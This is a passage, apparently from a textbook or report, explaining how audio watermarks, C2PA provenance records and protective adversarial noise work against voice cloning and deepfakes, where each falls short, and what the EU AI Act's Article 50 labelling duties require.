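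Google's SynthID watermarks audio by converting the waveform into a spectrogram, adding the mark there and converting the result back. Google also uses SynthID for pictures, video and text, with a separate method for each.

Watermarks survive many everyday changes. In Meta's own tests, software still detected AudioSeal's mark almost perfectly after MP3 compression, resampling and changes in volume, although one type of filtering made detection little better than guessing. Google says SynthID's audio mark withstands added noise, MP3 compression and changes of speed. Independent tests are less encouraging. *SoK: How Robust Is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (2025) examined nine methods and found that none withstood every kind of distortion. Another comparison, *A Comprehensive Real-World Assessment of Audio Watermarking Algorithms* (2025), found that neural codecs caused the most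 difficulty. These codecs keep mainly what a listener needs to hear, so they can remove a watermark designed to be inaudible.

### Signed records of origin

A provenance record is signed data that is attached to a file and states how the file was made and edited. The most widely used standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and other organisations founded in 2021.

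Suppose the teacher's school makes a video with an avatar service that supports C2PA. The service writes a statement recording that AI generated the video and when it did so. It calculates a hash, a short code that depends on every part of the file, and adds it to the statement. It then signs the statement with a secret digital key.

A viewer's software checks the signature with the matching public key and a certificate that identifies the key's owner. It also recalculates the hash, which will differ from the original if anyone has altered the video since the signing. An editing program that follows the standard can record its changes in a new signed statement that refers to the old one, so the file keeps a history of edits.

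The signature proves who made the statement and that the file hasn't changed since, but not that the statement is true or that the teacher agreed to the avatar. A camera with a valid key can also film a screen showing a deepfake.

The record is easy to lose by accident. A platform may drop it when it saves a smaller copy of a video, and a screenshot never contains it. In October 2025, *The Washington Post* uploaded a video from OpenAI's Sora, with its C2PA record, to eight social media platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about the video's origin, in a notice in its description. A watermark can carry a reference to a copy of the record in an online database, so software can recover the record after the file loses it.

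C2PA couldn't have helped Fideuram's chairman detect the false lawyer, because an ordinary telephone call has no file to attach a provenance record to. It is more useful for proving that a recording is genuine. If the teacher signed her lessons when she published them, she could show which version was hers. But most real recordings have no provenance record, so the lack of one is not a sign of forgery.

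### Why marking misses many clones

Watermarks and provenance records both depend on whoever runs the generator, because cloning software works without either. A company that offers cloning only through its own website can mark everything its customers make. An open model runs on a user's own computer, and its output has no mark unless the model's maker built one in. Several of the strongest cloning systems are free to download, and one runs on a phone.

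Marks from different companies may not help much if a viewer has to check each one with a separate program. A bank that found no SynthID mark in a call would have found no sign of Google's generators, but the call could still have come from another company's system or from a model that adds no mark.

Marking can identify a great deal of lawful synthetic media and material that people make carelessly on popular services. It can also help a company establish whether its own product made a harmful clip. However, a missing mark does not prove that a clip is genuine, because a careful fraudster could have avoided or removed it.

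### Noise that protects a recording

A person can also add protective noise to a recording x before publishing it, to make it harder to clone. One approach looks for changes δ that move the recording's speaker embedding as far as possible from the true one, while keeping every change small enough to be hard to hear:

maximise ‖ E(x + δ) − E(x) ‖, with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

E is a speaker encoder and ε is the largest change allowed. A listener still hears the teacher, but a cloning program that uses a similar encoder gets the wrong description of her voice. Shi and colleagues mention the same idea for photographs, with changes meant to resist face swaps and other edits.

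In 2023, the developers of AntiFake, a program from Washington University in St. Louis, reported that it protected recordings in more than 95% of cases, even against cloning systems it hadn't been designed for. Later researchers also tested recordings that had been cleaned before cloning. *De-AntiFake* (2025) found that existing clean-up methods removed a considerable part of the protection, although the clones were still worse than those made from unprotected speech. The paper's own method, designed for the purpose, removed more. Jin and colleagues' test of SPEC gave a more favourable result, but it didn't include a countermeasure of that kind.

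The teacher has to choose her noise when she publishes a lesson, but anyone who keeps a copy can try again with a newer cloning system. The noise also can't protect recordings that are already online, and a few unprotected seconds are enough for a recognisable clone. Protective noise may put off someone who tries a standard tool once, but it would be unwise to publish sensitive recordings on the assumption that it will protect them.

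### Labelling duties in the EU

Article 50 of the EU AI Act divides responsibility between the companies that provide AI systems and the people and organisations that use them:

| Who | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a generator new to the market | Mark synthetic sound, pictures, video and text so that software can recognise them | 2 August 2026 |
| Provider of a generator on the market before 2 August 2026 | The same | 2 December 2026 |
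| Provider of a system that converses with people | Make sure they know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| User who makes a deepfake | Disclose that it is artificial | 2 August 2026 |

The 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, set the later date for older generators. It also postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, but it didn't delay the labelling duties in the same way. All the duties in the table now apply.

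The Act requires marks to be effective, robust, reliable and compatible with other systems, as far as technically feasible, but it doesn't prescribe a technique. Since watermarks and provenance records fail in different circumstances, using both is a reasonable way to meet that standard. Tools that only help with standard editing, or that don't substantially alter the user's input, don't have to mark their output.

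Users have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes, because viewers can't see a machine-readable mark. They must give people clear notice no later than when they first see or hear the deepfake. If a work is evidently artistic, satirical or fictional, the notice may take a form that doesn't spoil it. Disclosure helps people know what they are watching, but many viewers are still influenced by a video they know to be fake. Breaking these rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

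The Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its other rules, but not from Article 50. Enforcement is harder when a developer outside the EU gives a model away and people run it on their own computers. The user's duty to label excludes purely personal, non-professional activity, so someone who clones a friend's voice for a private birthday joke doesn't have to label it. Fraud doesn't qualify for that exception just because it is committed from home, but someone already committing fraud has little reason to add a label.
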